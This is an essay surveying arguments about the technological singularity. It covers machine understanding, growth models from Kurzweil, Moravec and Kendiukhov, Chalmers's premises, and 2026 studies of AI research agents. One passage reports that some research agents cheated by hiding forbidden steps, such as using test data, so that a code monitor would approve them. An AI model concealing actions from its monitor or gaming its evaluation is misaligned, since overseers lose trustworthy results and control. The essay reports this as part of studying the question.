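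Their confidence also varies. They write that no conclusion can be reached about the singularity because AI is still in its infancy, but a few pages later they conclude that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence". Their evidence is a story about gravitational waves. A detector at Hanford, Washington, picked up a signal from two merging neutron stars, but because of a glitch, software had rejected the matching signal at a second detector in Louisiana. The scientist Reed Essick found it by going through the data by hand. One program's mistake is a good reason for a person to have checked that program, but it can't support a claim about all future AI.

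### Performance without understanding

The simplest reply to Logan is that a singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, depends only on what machines can do. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 definition Müller quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would follow. David Chalmers later developed this reasoning into a longer argument. Even if the explosion might not follow, Good's definition concerns only the machine's abilities.

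Critics often answer that simulating a thing is different from doing it, but this depends on what is being simulated. Searle points out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A computer that simulates an engineer designing a chip, however, produces a chip design that a factory can use. An intelligence explosion would consist largely of work like this, which produces designs, programs and proofs.

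This is a problem for Kornwachs under his own definitions. He counts even a perfect simulation of human abilities as weak AI. A machine that perfectly simulated the people who design computers would therefore be weak AI, yet it could design its successor. He also cites Voss's list of eight properties that a machine would need to match human cognitive ability, including learning something new from a single example, managing conflicting goals and recognising people's emotions. Nearly all eight are testable abilities, and the machine has to recognise emotions but not feel them.

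Logan and Braga's criticism still applies to believers who measure intelligence by computing speed. Müller also sees an obvious weakness in Kurzweil's equating intelligence with processing power. Speed alone doesn't make a machine a better scientist, so it would need many other abilities before it could take over AI research. Anyone who thinks those abilities require understanding has to say which ones and why.

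### Autonomy in and out of the loop

Kornwachs thinks autonomy is where understanding might be needed, and he divides it into three stages. A missile that a person steers remotely is at the lowest stage, "in the loop". He says such a device isn't really autonomous, although people call it that in public debates. An air-defence system that fires at incoming rockets while an officer watches and can stop it is "on the loop". Only a system at the third stage, "out of the loop", would program itself.

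His claim that autonomous systems need at least weak AI makes sense for the air-defence system, which must distinguish rockets from birds and airliners. A remotely steered missile may need no AI. He leaves open whether the out-of-the-loop stage also needs strong AI.

Müller distinguishes technical autonomy from philosophical autonomy. A machine has more technical autonomy the less it depends on human control. Philosophical autonomy is the basis of responsibility and personhood. A machine can have a good deal of technical autonomy without anyone being inclined to hold it responsible for its actions.

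Kornwachs moves between the two. Early in his chapter, he writes that a technology that no longer needs people would have to develop "its own and genuine intentions". That sounds like philosophical autonomy, and a machine with genuine intentions might well need a mind. But his definition of the out-of-the-loop stage requires only a high degree of technical autonomy, since the system's highest goals can come from its programmers. Machines with that much autonomy could set off an intelligence explosion while pursuing a goal that a company had given them.

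His table of human and machine abilities contains one possible reason to doubt that computers could get that far. He says that self-referential expressions make self-consciousness impossible on ordinary computers. But a program can easily contain a copy of its own code, change the copy and run the result, so it could edit itself even if it couldn't be conscious of itself.

### Machines that do research

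Recent AI systems allow a more direct test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave research agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten "alignment failures" in other language models. An alignment failure is a way in which a model behaves contrary to what its developers want. The ten included sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception and following harmful requests.

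For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, picked a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for the other agents. The agent then started again in a fresh session, keeping only a file of notes on what it had tried. This setup closely resembles Searle's room, with its rule book and scratch paper.

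The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. On average, the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. In another 30 runs, agents started from a human idea, but they did no better than when they chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150.

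The comparison favoured the agents in some ways. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, the human baseline was low because no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Even so, finding methods that work is a large part of what researchers do, and these agents did it for days without anyone telling them what to try next.

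People were still involved, though. They chose the failures, the tests, the rules and the budget, and the monitor could reject an agent's code. The agents also trained other models rather than themselves. The closest thing to self-improvement was a smaller experiment in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the same company. With only about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures.

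Some agents also tried to get around the controls. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. A few agents hid a forbidden step, such as the use of test data, so that the monitor would approve their code. "Hid" is a natural word for this, and a person who did the same would certainly have intended to deceive, but the agents' behaviour doesn't show whether they intended anything. Either way, the people who have to stop the cheating face the same problem.

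Someone who accepts Searle's argument has no reason to think that these agents understood anything about deception or sycophancy, since they only ran programs. For that person, the experiment is direct evidence that machines can do original research without understanding it. Someone who accepts strong AI can't draw this conclusion, because the agents may have understood their work and succeeded for that reason. The result is therefore most awkward for critics like Logan, who argue that computers can't drive a singularity because they can't have minds.

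Such a critic might fall back on tasks with no clear score. The agents could improve because a program scored each attempt, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks in alignment research are too fuzzy for that. Automated researchers might then produce work that looks compelling but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The critic could say that these tasks require understanding. This is a reasonable guess about where machines will struggle, but it is a prediction about performance, so better performance would refute it. The critic would also have to explain why human researchers, who do understand their work, are expected to miss some of the same errors.

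### Whether present systems are conscious

The best-known attempt to find out more directly whether AI systems have experiences is a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises. They derived 14 features to look for in a machine from five scientific theories of consciousness. One of these, global workspace theory, ties consciousness to making information available throughout a system. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the 14 features.

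In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) weigh the theories against each other and reach a similar verdict, expressed in terms of probability. They find that the evidence is against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but that it isn't decisive and is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment run on newer models, to which neither result applies directly.

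Neither approach can settle the dispute over strong AI. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out that Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, the view that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the machine is made of. Searle denies something very close to this, so a machine with all 14 features would not change his mind. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) adds that some theories contradict each other about what to look for, so the same system could count as conscious on one theory and unconscious on another. If consciousness comes from features of living organisms that no computation captures, present AI systems are not conscious.

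A system may also have either consciousness or understanding without the other. Searle's 1980 argument is about whether symbols mean anything to the machine, while these studies are about whether the machine has experiences. A newborn presumably feels hunger without understanding any language. Even a reliable test for experience might therefore not show whether Chen and colleagues' agents understood the papers they wrote.

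## Continuing progress and the growth a singularity needs

The chain argument also assumes that technology will continue to progress. Kornwachs calls this a belief in continuous progress, which could mean that progress never stops, that it continues at a steady rate, or that it accelerates.

Progress can continue forever without passing a fixed limit. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, imagines an AI system that improves itself forever, but with each improvement half the size of the last. A system that starts at 1 and first gains 0.5 reaches 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, but never 2.

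A steady rate can mean the same amount every year or the same percentage. A library with 10,000 books that buys 1,000 a year will have 60,000 after 50 years. If its collection grows by 10 per cent a year, it will have nearly 1.2 million. This second kind of growth is exponential, and it counts as accelerating if one measures the number of books added each year, which keeps rising, but not if one measures the percentage, which stays the same.

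Intelligence, unlike books, has no agreed unit. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Anyone who claims that machine intelligence is accelerating therefore has to say what scale they are using.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gave the best-known argument that progress accelerates. As *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains, Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows fast for a while and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But a new technology then builds on the old one and rises more steeply, as transistors did after vacuum tubes. These curves add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

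His explanation is that each stage of technology provides better tools for making the next. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a published exchange, Kurzweil applies this to computers. He puts the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, twice his 2005 figure. Extending a curve fitted to twentieth-century calculating machines, he expects that much computing power to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. He adds that even a large error in the brain estimate would make little difference. On his curve, a tenfold error would move the 2023 date by only about three years.

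The dates depend much more on the shape of the curve. Better tools are a good reason to expect progress to contribute to further progress, but they don't show how strong this effect is.

### Kurzweil and Moravec's equations

In the same exchange, Kurzweil reports a discussion with Moravec about the strength of this feedback. He uses V for the computing power a given sum of money buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Leaving out the constants,

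V = W and dW/dt = V, so dW/dt = W.

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate, as in the second library, so the more there is, the faster it grows. This growth is exponential and never becomes infinite.

Moravec objected in an email of February 1999 that this was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. One might halve the work needed to sort a list, another might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a third might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make the computer eight times as powerful, and ten such inventions would make it 1,024 times as powerful. Moravec therefore proposed that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge:

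V = exp(W), so dW/dt = exp(W).

If V is 1 at the start, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t). V is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at t = 1. The unit of time depends on the constants, but V becomes infinite at a finite date whatever they are.

Moravec soon conceded that this was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. The two men then looked for the weakest assumption that would still lead to infinity, and found that V = W² was enough. Kurzweil noticed how easily this could come about. If knowledge makes each computer more powerful and also raises spending on computers in the same proportion, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. He adds 1 to the equation, which lets knowledge grow from nothing:

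dW/dt = W² + 1, so W = tan t.

This becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

Kurzweil concluded that only "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separates a singularity as a wall, where the rate of change becomes infinite, from More's surge. He assumed that real growth would stop short of infinity. His conclusion is also a reason not to rely on any of these equations for a forecast, because neither man could measure W, so they had no evidence about whether computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, to its square or to something in between.

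### The double exponential

Kurzweil's preferred model keeps V = W but adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially with time. Knowledge then grows at the rate N × W. With a, b, c and d as constants, he prints the solution as

V = a × (b^(ct))^(dt).

He calls this a double exponential, meaning a curve whose rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. But raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to

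V = a × b^(cd × t²),

which is only an exponential of t squared. His assumptions do lead to a true double exponential. If spending grows as exp(gt) and knowledge starts at 1, the solution is

W = exp((exp(gt) − 1)/g).

The two curves soon separate. Suppose computing power doubles once in the first decade. On an exponential of t squared, it doubles three times in the second decade, five in the third and seven in the fourth, making 100 doublings in a century. On a double exponential, it might double twice in the second decade, four times in the third and eight in the fourth, making 1,023 doublings in a century. But neither curve becomes infinite at any date.

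The mistake doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential. On that curve, computing power per dollar doubled about every four years in 1900 and about every 1.2 years in 2000.

His model avoids infinity because spending rises on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much people have learned. In the V = W² model, spending depends on knowledge, so each gain in knowledge also speeds up later gains by increasing spending.

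### A general rule

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) gives a rule that covers most of these cases. If I is the level of machine intelligence, the rule is

dI/dt = k × I^p.

The constant k sets the initial speed of growth, and p sets how strongly the present level affects further growth. If I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of p.

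| p | I after 10 years | I after 20 years | When I becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | Never |
| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | Year 20 |
| 2 | Infinite | No value | Year 10 |

When p is 0.5, the yearly gain keeps increasing, but the growth rate falls from 10 per cent at the start to 5 per cent in year 20. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds ten years, however many doublings follow, so the value of I can become infinite at a finite date.

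Moravec placed the threshold somewhere between V = W and V = W². Under this rule, any p above 1 is enough. The singularity arrives after 1/((p − 1) × k) years, which is a hundred years when p is 1.1. Kendiukhov also describes feedback slightly stronger than p = 1, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of I. This produces a true double exponential, which does not reach infinity in finite time.

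Progress can therefore continue without end, and even accelerate, without producing a mathematical singularity. A singularity of this kind requires feedback that is strong enough and stays that way. Kendiukhov expects such feedback because he thinks machines will take over the design of AI. While people do the work, the designers' ability stays about the same and AI improves exponentially. Once AI does the work, the designers improve along with what they design, and p rises from 1 to 2. To illustrate, he assumes that AI's ability doubles every 18 months and starts 100 times below the human level. It then reaches the human level in ten years and becomes infinite just over two years later. The rise in p depends on whether machines can do the designers' job, which they might do without understanding anything.

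Real machines can't become infinitely intelligent, and Kendiukhov treats infinity as a sign that an abrupt change is coming. A surge doesn't require infinity, and exponential growth might be enough, depending on its speed. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a quantity growing by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years takes only 20 years.

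### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that exponential or faster growth in machine intelligence is unlikely to last long enough for a singularity. He recalls a well-known 1960 model that fitted past population growth and implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Fisher and Severini mention that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who began by extrapolating from coal output, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

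Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put far more people and money into research. Research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteenfold over that time. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries are made first, whoever is looking for them.

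These figures also undermine Bostrom's argument for growth that becomes infinite. He supposes that a system takes less effort to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He appeals to Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind it was roughly constant, but in fact the effort increased enormously. Chalmers supposes that an increase in a machine's intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to design machines. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that a single example from the beginning of a field, when discoveries are easiest, is weak evidence that such growth can last.

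Bostrom and Chalmers therefore haven't shown that feedback will be strong enough, but Thorstad hasn't shown that it will be too weak. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research became 18 times less productive over that period, each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more effort than the one before. If machines did the research, growth would speed up when doubling their ability added more than 15 per cent to the total research effort, and slow down when it added less. AI may be harder to improve than chips were, so 15 per cent is only a guide, but diminishing returns alone don't settle whether growth would speed up.

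Bottlenecks are a stronger objection because extra researchers may not help with them. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Even if a machine could design a new chip in an afternoon, someone would still have to build the factory. Thorstad adds that energy and materials are limited, and that the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

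He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The weather forecasts are stronger evidence for his claim.

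Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, grows steadily if the two keep pace, and reaches a singularity if innovations multiply faster. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that overall research productivity halves about every 13 years, and they treat this as a problem for people who expect a singularity. But steady exponential growth can still continue if research effort doubles every 13 years. The number of human researchers can't double forever, so machines might eventually have to supply the increase. In that case, the two premises of the chain argument are not independent, because continuing progress would itself require machines that can do research.

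The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about when the curves will level off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data can't easily settle the disagreement. Modis's own forecasts have also gone wrong. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put it at about 92 per cent in the United States and still rising. They conclude that the dispute is more about philosophies of history than about facts. That seems too strong for forecasts that give dates, because people can check them, as they can now check Adams's.

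### Progress that makes life better

"Progress" can also mean that life is getting better, and Philippe Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, accuses transhumanists of assuming this without evidence. He argues first that technology has made human extinction more likely. He counts one or two kinds of risk to the species before 1945, chiefly asteroids and comets, and notes that Bostrom later listed 23. This comparison is weak evidence, because the count depends on how finely one divides the risks, and four of Bostrom's categories are just "something unforeseen". Verdoux also cites experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but they cover different events and periods, so they can't show a trend.

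Verdoux's historical argument is better. Technology often creates the problems it later gets credit for solving. If engineers one day build microscopic robots to stop other microscopic robots from consuming the planet, people will be about as safe as they were before either kind existed. His third argument draws on the anthropologist Mark Cohen's evidence that health declined when people took up farming and, for most people, did not clearly recover until the twentieth century. Kurzweil makes progress look steadier than it was by comparing the present with the disease-ridden Europe of a few centuries ago.

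None of this makes a singularity less likely. Technology could become more powerful every year while life got worse, and one of Verdoux's arguments about risk relies on exponential technological growth. He does not reject transhumanism, which he thinks needs only progress towards particular goals, such as better drugs for memory. He thinks developing enhancement technologies is dangerous but safer than trying to give them up. His position shows that someone can be a transhumanist without believing that life has generally improved over history.

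### The pace of change in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured directly how fast AI is getting better at AI research. It tested "experimental research taste", the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, by giving 20 models released since 2023 eight open-ended research problems. Each model chose the experiments, and a second AI system, the same in every run, coded and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

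Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, ignoring computing time, they found no acceleration. Scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

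Both trends come from the same runs. Scores usually rise quickly at first and then flatten out, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The faster trend matters more if AI research depends mostly on getting good results sooner, and the slower one matters more if it depends on results that people could not have reached at all.

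Jaffe and Sherburn also put the three-month figure into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. The model's probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better choice of experiments is enough to make AI progress self-sustaining, rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive substitution. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that problems with quick, easily checked results are typical of AI research. Under Kendiukhov's rule, some value of k will match the present growth rate for any value of p, so a fast rate doesn't show that growth will become infinite. To tell the curves apart, researchers would have to see how the rate changes as AI improves. A single change of pace is some evidence of stronger feedback, but it could also come from one year of unusually fast progress.

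Other measurements also show fast progress. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

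The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. It also reported that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. This growth doesn't refute Thorstad's point about physical limits, since companies can add capacity by buying more chips as well as better ones.

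The American economy shows nothing comparable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported in December that output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revising the November figure in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth since 1947 has averaged 2.2 per cent a year, which doubles output per hour in about 32 years. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but single quarters vary a lot. A reader of More's newsletter calculated that US productivity rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. A reply in the same discussion conceded that there was no sign yet of faster economic growth, but added that many people who expect a singularity expect a sudden break in the trend.

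The AI figures and the productivity figures differ partly because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and partly because of bottlenecks. Suppose a firm's staff spend 10 of every 100 hours writing software, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The same work now takes 91 hours, a one-time gain of about 10 per cent in output per hour. New technology also takes time to spread. In 2002, More told Kurzweil that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved in the mid-1990s, because firms first had to reorganise their work. Kurzweil answered that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last.

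A 2.4 per cent rise in national productivity is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because one could begin in a few laboratories while national productivity hardly changed. It is better evidence that a surge is not yet under way, because a surge would already be changing how most people live and work.

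## What "singularity" names, and the routes that lead there

People use "singularity" for both a surge and an intelligence explosion, but these are different events, and national productivity is better evidence about the first than the second. Other writers use the word for a limit on prediction or for accelerating change in general. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, people have used the term inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

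Some of the confusion over "singularity" dates from the word's earliest use for technological change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that kept accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term in a 1983 opinion article and made it widely known ten years later in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he remarks that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. Vinge himself considers greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, and says that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

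Vinge (2005) explains in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that a singularity in mathematics is a place where something stops behaving regularly. Infinity is only one way for that to happen, and Vinge did not mean that anything has to become infinite. He also had physics in mind, where a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly.

### Horizon, explosion, acceleration and surge

In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More gave three definitions of "singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sorted the discussion into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. The two lists overlap but don't quite match.

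Both include a prediction horizon, a point beyond which people can't say anything useful about the future. Some put it at a fixed date, often around 2035, but More thinks it could also move. Faster change reduces how many years ahead people can see, while the horizon recedes as they advance. Kurzweil agreed, and added that people who merge with their technology will be able to follow changes that would baffle anyone today.

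Yudkowsky calls this school the Event Horizon and names Vinge as its advocate. In its modest form, it holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, that future is completely unpredictable, because only someone equally smart could know what a smarter mind would do. The strong form goes too far, since a visitor to a city can predict that a taxi will end up at the airport without knowing which streets the driver will take.

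An intelligence explosion is also on both lists, but More's definition is narrower. In his AI-Singularity, or Moravec's Singularity, superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and leaves people behind. In happier versions, the machines then raise people to their own level by uploading them. Yudkowsky includes any technology that makes minds smarter, since smarter minds can improve the technology again. He expects people with brain-computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. In the strong form of this view, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

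The other school Yudkowsky describes is accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil. Its supporters hold that technological advances speed up later advances. Some add that this change follows curves smooth enough for people to predict when AI will arrive.

More does not separately define accelerating change, but he assumes it in his account of the surge. He describes the surge as a historically brief passage to a posthuman condition of agelessness, superintelligence and control over one's own body and emotions. He calls it a singularity because it would be an unprecedented break with the past, and because people today would find the result largely incomprehensible. But it would not happen overnight. Each person could become posthuman gradually, and different people could be at different stages. More thought it fairly likely that lifespans would increase greatly before anyone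 became superintelligent, so a surge could begin with medicine. His best guess was that it would happen around the middle of this century, though he thought war or a cultural revolt against change could prevent it. Kurzweil doubted that a revolt could, since two world wars had not slowed the trends he followed.

According to Yudkowsky, the modest claims of the three schools support each other, but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the computers of 2099. If the future after that point is unpredictable, nobody can make this forecast. If there is an intelligence explosion, progress will outpace the old curve and the forecast will be far too low. So anyone who uses Kurzweil's curves to predict when an explosion will start can't rely on them after it does.

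More returned to the subject in 2025 with two newsletter essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*. He asks, in a sentence that a reader quotes from the August essay, whether people can "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH". The abbreviations presumably stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. If so, he still distinguishes these ideas and treats it as an open question whether people can have fast progress without the other two.

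Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In a 2013 overview, he and his co-authors had left superintelligence out of the definition because they took it to be implied. By "discontinuity" Eden means a turning point in human history, which could last a few hours or several decades. This definition is loose enough to include even More's surge, although More says it would change the human condition "rapidly but not discontinuously". Von Neumann's remark, which Eden treats as the standard definition, fits Eden's account less well because it doesn't mention superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the arrival of superintelligence need not matter more than earlier increases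 in complexity.

Eden's more useful distinction is between a scenario in which a machine becomes superintelligent and one in which people do, having merged with their technology. He blames much of the confusion about the singularity on journalists and critics who mix up the two, since the first is often a story about human extinction and the second about the end of disease and ageing.

### Good's argument for an explosion

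In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how an intelligence explosion might happen. He began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the cost, and one with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton for slightly more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at this stage, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

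*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) generalized this into the argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would set off an intelligence explosion. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought this proviso hopeless, because such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than people are tools of rabbits.

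The argument has a small gap, because a machine might design better machines than people can and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap by supposing that people designed the first machine. That machine is then no better than the best machine people can design, so if it can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself. Good also moves quickly from what the machines could do to what would happen, although in 1962 he had noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

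Good's argument doesn't require the machine to feel or understand anything. He replied to the objection that machines can't be properly motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. He said that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain after all. He thought that engineers would need to know more about human thought, and he had little doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would have to contain some physical form of memory and meaning, but his argument doesn't depend on these views about how to build the machine.

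### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers keeps the word "singularity" for an intelligence explosion. He sets aside a looser sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable results, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how demanding the strict sense is: growth can become infinite only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.)

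He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
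4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers commits himself to much less than Kurzweil does.

Chalmers supports the premise that there will be AI by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, that is, simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The main objection is that the brain does something no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since his argument doesn't require an AI to be an ordinary computer.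 If Penrose is right, the strong AI thesis is false, but there could still be AI in Chalmers's sense. The reply wouldn't work if something non-physical steered the brain, but Chalmers sees little evidence for that.

Searle objects that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence, for this argument, entirely in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He believes that a machine with the same computational structure as a brain would have a mind, which is close to the strong AI thesis, but he doesn't rely on that belief here. He says that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

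In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Now that AI systems carry out original research, his first premise is much harder to dispute.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sex produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as he points out, better sex doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. He answers that people can nearly always improve programs and learning methods, and that emulated researchers running at high speed could help find an extendible method.

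More doubted this step too. *Singularity Analysis* quotes him as observing that most people doubt human-level AI but accept an immediate jump from there to superhuman intelligence, while he had the opposite reaction. Chalmers can accept much of this doubt, because More questioned an immediate jump and Chalmers allows several decades for it.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the most vulnerable. It rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the assumption about design ability that Thorstad attacks. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the designers of the first. But if the gains keep halving, as in Walsh's example, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those designers.

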